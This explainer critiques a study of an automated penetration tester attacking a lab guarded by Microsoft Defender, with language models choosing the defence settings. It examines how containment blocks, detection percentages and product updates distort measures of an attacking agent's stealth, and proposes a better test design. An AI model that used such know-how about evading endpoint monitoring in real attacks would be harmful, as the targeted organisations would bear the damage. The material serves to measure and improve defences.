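NodeZero keeps its own record of what worked, which provides an independent check on Defender's record. In 15 cases, a target machine retrieved NodeZero's program but something prevented it from running. Defender recorded a matching block on the same machine within five minutes in 13 of those cases, but not in the other two.

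Of these blocks, 13% were missing, although with only 15 cases the true share could be between about 2% and 40%. The 13% figure may also be an underestimate, because five minutes either side is a wide window. In the busiest baseline attack, Defender recorded 991 blocks. If they were spread evenly over two hours and eight machines, any ten-minute window on one machine would contain about ten, and almost any failed action would match one by chance.

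Without the attacker's record, nobody would have known that the two blocks were missing. An agent's harness can supply the same kind of record, but a command may fail because the agent made a mistake, not because the product blocked it. The evaluator therefore also needs to run the same commands on an identical machine without the product.

### The part of Defender that acts on its own

Defender also contains attackers without relying on a rule the customer has chosen. Prinos and Brush call this layer Automated Investigation and Response, while Microsoft now calls the same kind of containment "automatic attack disruption" in its documentation. According to Microsoft, the software combines signals from machines, accounts, email and cloud applications into one incident, identifies which of these the attacker controls, and contains them. A contained account still exists in the organisation's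 directory, but protected machines restrict its logins, file access and network connections.

Microsoft says it keeps confidence in these containments at 99% or higher, based on real customer data. Prinos and Brush couldn't test this claim about precision because their lab had no innocent users for Defender to contain by mistake.

Across the 16 attacks after the baselines, the autonomous layer accounted for 4,707 recorded blocks and the rules that the models chose accounted for 51, or about 1% of the total. Crediting all the blocks to the defending model would therefore mostly measure Microsoft's software. These counts exaggerate the gap, though, because the hourly limit applies to the rules and not to containment.

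The 4,707 blocks also came from fewer than 4,707 decisions. Microsoft states that the event table Prinos and Brush used records the activity that a containment blocks, not the containment itself. One decision can therefore produce hundreds of blocks if the attacker keeps using the contained account. That seems to have happened here, because Defender contained essentially one account, the one through which NodeZero first got in, and did not contain the administrator and other accounts that NodeZero also used.

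For a stealth test, the time of the first containment is far more useful than the number of later blocks. Since July 2025, Microsoft has offered a separate table that includes the containment actions. The evaluator should also vary the agent's starting account, since an agent that began with one of the accounts Defender ignored might have looked much stealthier.

### Why the blocks rose from 111 to 991

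In the baseline attack on 18 May, Defender recorded 111 blocks from containment. Two days later, another baseline attack on the same lab with the same settings produced 991 blocks, including kinds that had not appeared before. Prinos and Brush conclude that the autonomous layer had changed without any action by them.

That is plausible, because Microsoft updates the layer's models continuously. It also lists a preview feature for May 2026 that lets the layer isolate a compromised machine. But the attacks themselves could have raised the count. Old alerts had made Defender shut down NodeZero in the early trials, and the researchers began a full clean-up between runs only after Pair 2, when both baselines had already run. NodeZero's route through the network also varied from run to run, and a run that relied more on the contained account would have been blocked more often.

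The table gives the number of containment blocks in each pair's baseline attack and in the last attack under each model's settings. The counts leave out blocked remote-desktop sessions.

| Pair | Full clean-up between runs | Baseline | Last attack, Sonnet 4.6 | Last attack, Foundation-Sec-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | 991 | 305 | 303 |
| 2 | No | 111 | 387 | 86 |
| 3 | Yes | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 | Yes | 71 | 34 | 924 |

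Baselines fell sharply once the clean-up began, which suggests that leftover alerts had inflated the earlier ones. But leftover alerts can't explain everything. In Pair 4, Foundation-Sec-8B's only choice was to leave LSA protection off, so the one attack faced the same settings as the baseline, yet blocks rose from 71 to 924.

Two attacks under identical settings differed by a factor of 13, which would hide most differences between agents. The cause could be a change in Microsoft's software, chance differences in NodeZero's route, or a flaw in the clean-up. Releasing a contained account was the one step the researchers couldn't automate, and an account still contained from an earlier attack would cause blocks from the start of the next.

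### What the detection percentages count

Prinos and Brush's results table also shows that, at baseline, Defender detected 96% to 100% of events and prevented 0% to 3%. A reader could easily conclude that Defender notices almost everything an attacker does but stops almost none of it.

The denominator is too large for that reading. The four baseline attacks contain between 1,475 and 3,479 events each, which is 12 to 29 times NodeZero's average of about 119 attacker events per attack. The table's events come from joining NodeZero's actions to Defender's records, and one action can apparently fill many rows.

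Suppose an attacker takes 100 actions, and Defender has 100 records near each of 20 actions and none near the other 80. The joined table then has 2,000 rows with a Defender record and 80 without, so 96% of the rows contain a detection, even though Defender detected only 20% of the actions.

The prevention rates leave out most of Defender's containment blocks, which were either not matched to an attacker's action or not counted as preventions. Pair 2's baseline has a prevention rate of 0%, yet Defender recorded 111 containment blocks during that attack. Pair 1's baseline has a prevention rate of 2.6%, or about 47 of 1,790 events, but Defender recorded 991 containment blocks.

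Comparing percentages between attacks is also unreliable, because the total number of events can change. In Pair 1, the number of prevented events rose only from about 47 to 86 under Foundation-Sec-8B's settings. The prevention rate rose about sixfold, from 2.6% to 15.4%, because the total number of events also fell from 1,790 to 560.

It is also unclear what Prinos and Brush count as a detection, beyond "any EDR detection". *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen et al., 2024) explains that MITRE's lowest category of detection means only that the product recorded an event, without determining whether it was malicious. Such a record raises no alarm. If the table counts such records, its detection rate is weak evidence of whether an analyst would have noticed NodeZero.

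Prinos and Brush write that their findings support those of Karantzas and Patsakis, who found that endpoint products fail to block or log most attacks. Prinos and Brush's figures are not enough to confirm this, because their published table doesn't give the share of NodeZero's actions that Defender recorded, raised an alert about or blocked.

### Designing a stealth test around the product

An account that stays contained after one run can distort the next, even if the evaluator has cleared the old alerts. Microsoft's incident page now shows whether each containment is still active, so the evaluator can wait until all of them have ended before starting another run.

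The order of the runs can also distort the results. Suppose Defender contains 20% of agents in the first week of a test and 60% in the second, because Microsoft has updated it. If all the framework runs took place in the first week and all the native-utility runs in the second, agents using native utilities would seem to be contained three times as often, even if the choice of tools made no difference. Randomizing the order would avoid this, but a noisy framework run could still affect the result of the quiet run after it, so the reset is still necessary.

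Running a fixed, scripted attack at the start and end of each day would help reveal changes in the product. A script suits this better than NodeZero because the script takes the same steps every time. Prinos and Brush used one baseline attack per pair and acknowledge that a single baseline may not represent the product several attacks later.

The evaluator has to match each alert to one of the agent's actions and establish which part of the product responded. Prinos and Brush recommend reporting the contributions of both the autonomous layer and the chosen rules. They advise against simply switching the layer off, because Microsoft leaves it fully on by default and many customers presumably do too. Running some attacks with the layer on and some with it off would show how much it raises or lowers an agent's apparent stealth.

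A product's name and version don't fully describe the defence being tested. Defender has more than 100 baseline settings, and even 100 simple on/off settings would allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰ combinations. Evaluators should publish the settings they used. They should also publish the exact test dates, because a version number may not reflect changes to the models Microsoft runs on its own servers.

Test results can go out of date within weeks when vendors update their products. In April 2026, Microsoft announced the general availability of rules that suppress alerts about common harmless activity, which could lower an alert count even if the agent hasn't changed. In June, after the tests by Prinos and Brush, it released a preview feature that inspects the prompts and tool calls of supported AI agents on Windows machines and can block risky actions. This could affect results for an agent whose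 harness runs on the compromised machine, if Microsoft supports that harness.

### Whether open-source tools are a better choice

Evaluators can avoid much of this drift by using open-source tools. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues used Wazuh and Velociraptor, which follow rules that the operator controls. An evaluator can keep the same version of these tools for a whole experiment, and other researchers can repeat the test without buying a Microsoft enterprise licence.

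Tests against open-source defences such as Wazuh and Velociraptor are less realistic. Six commercial vendors, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike, hold 57.7% of the enterprise market, according to figures Prinos and Brush cite. Wazuh and Velociraptor also have no equivalent of Defender's autonomous layer, so an agent that looks stealthy against Wazuh might lose its stolen account within minutes on a network with Defender. An open-source defence is the better choice for comparing two agents or two sets of tools, where stability matters most. To estimate how an agent would fare against a large company, the evaluator also needs to test it against a commercial product, with enough repeated runs to measure how much the product's behaviour varies.

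### How far the findings extend

Prinos and Brush tested one product in one lab. Microsoft designed the hourly limit, and other vendors may report events differently. The attacker was a commercial penetration tester, not a general-purpose language-model agent, and Prinos and Brush leave open whether their findings would hold for such an agent. An agent that tries many unplanned commands might trigger the rules and the autonomous layer in quite different proportions.

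They also turned off Defender's cloud-delivered protection, because Microsoft can change it at any time. This was a sensible way to reduce drift, but many organisations use that protection, so the block counts may understate what Defender can do. They analysed some of the telemetry by inspection, with help from Claude Opus 4.7, but used ordinary scripts to calculate the totals.

Their employer, Horizon3, sells a service that uses NodeZero to check how well customers' endpoint products respond to attacks, so it benefits commercially from evidence that those products are hard to assess. But the most important facts don't depend on trusting Horizon3, because Microsoft documents the hourly limit, the noisy credential rule and the difference between a containment and the blocks that follow it.

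The size of the drift is less certain, because the estimate comes from a handful of attacks in a single lab. Nobody appears to have published a replication. The closest later work, *BypassGym*, tests agents against six endpoint products, but it measures how often the agents get past the defences, not how consistently the products report what the agents did.
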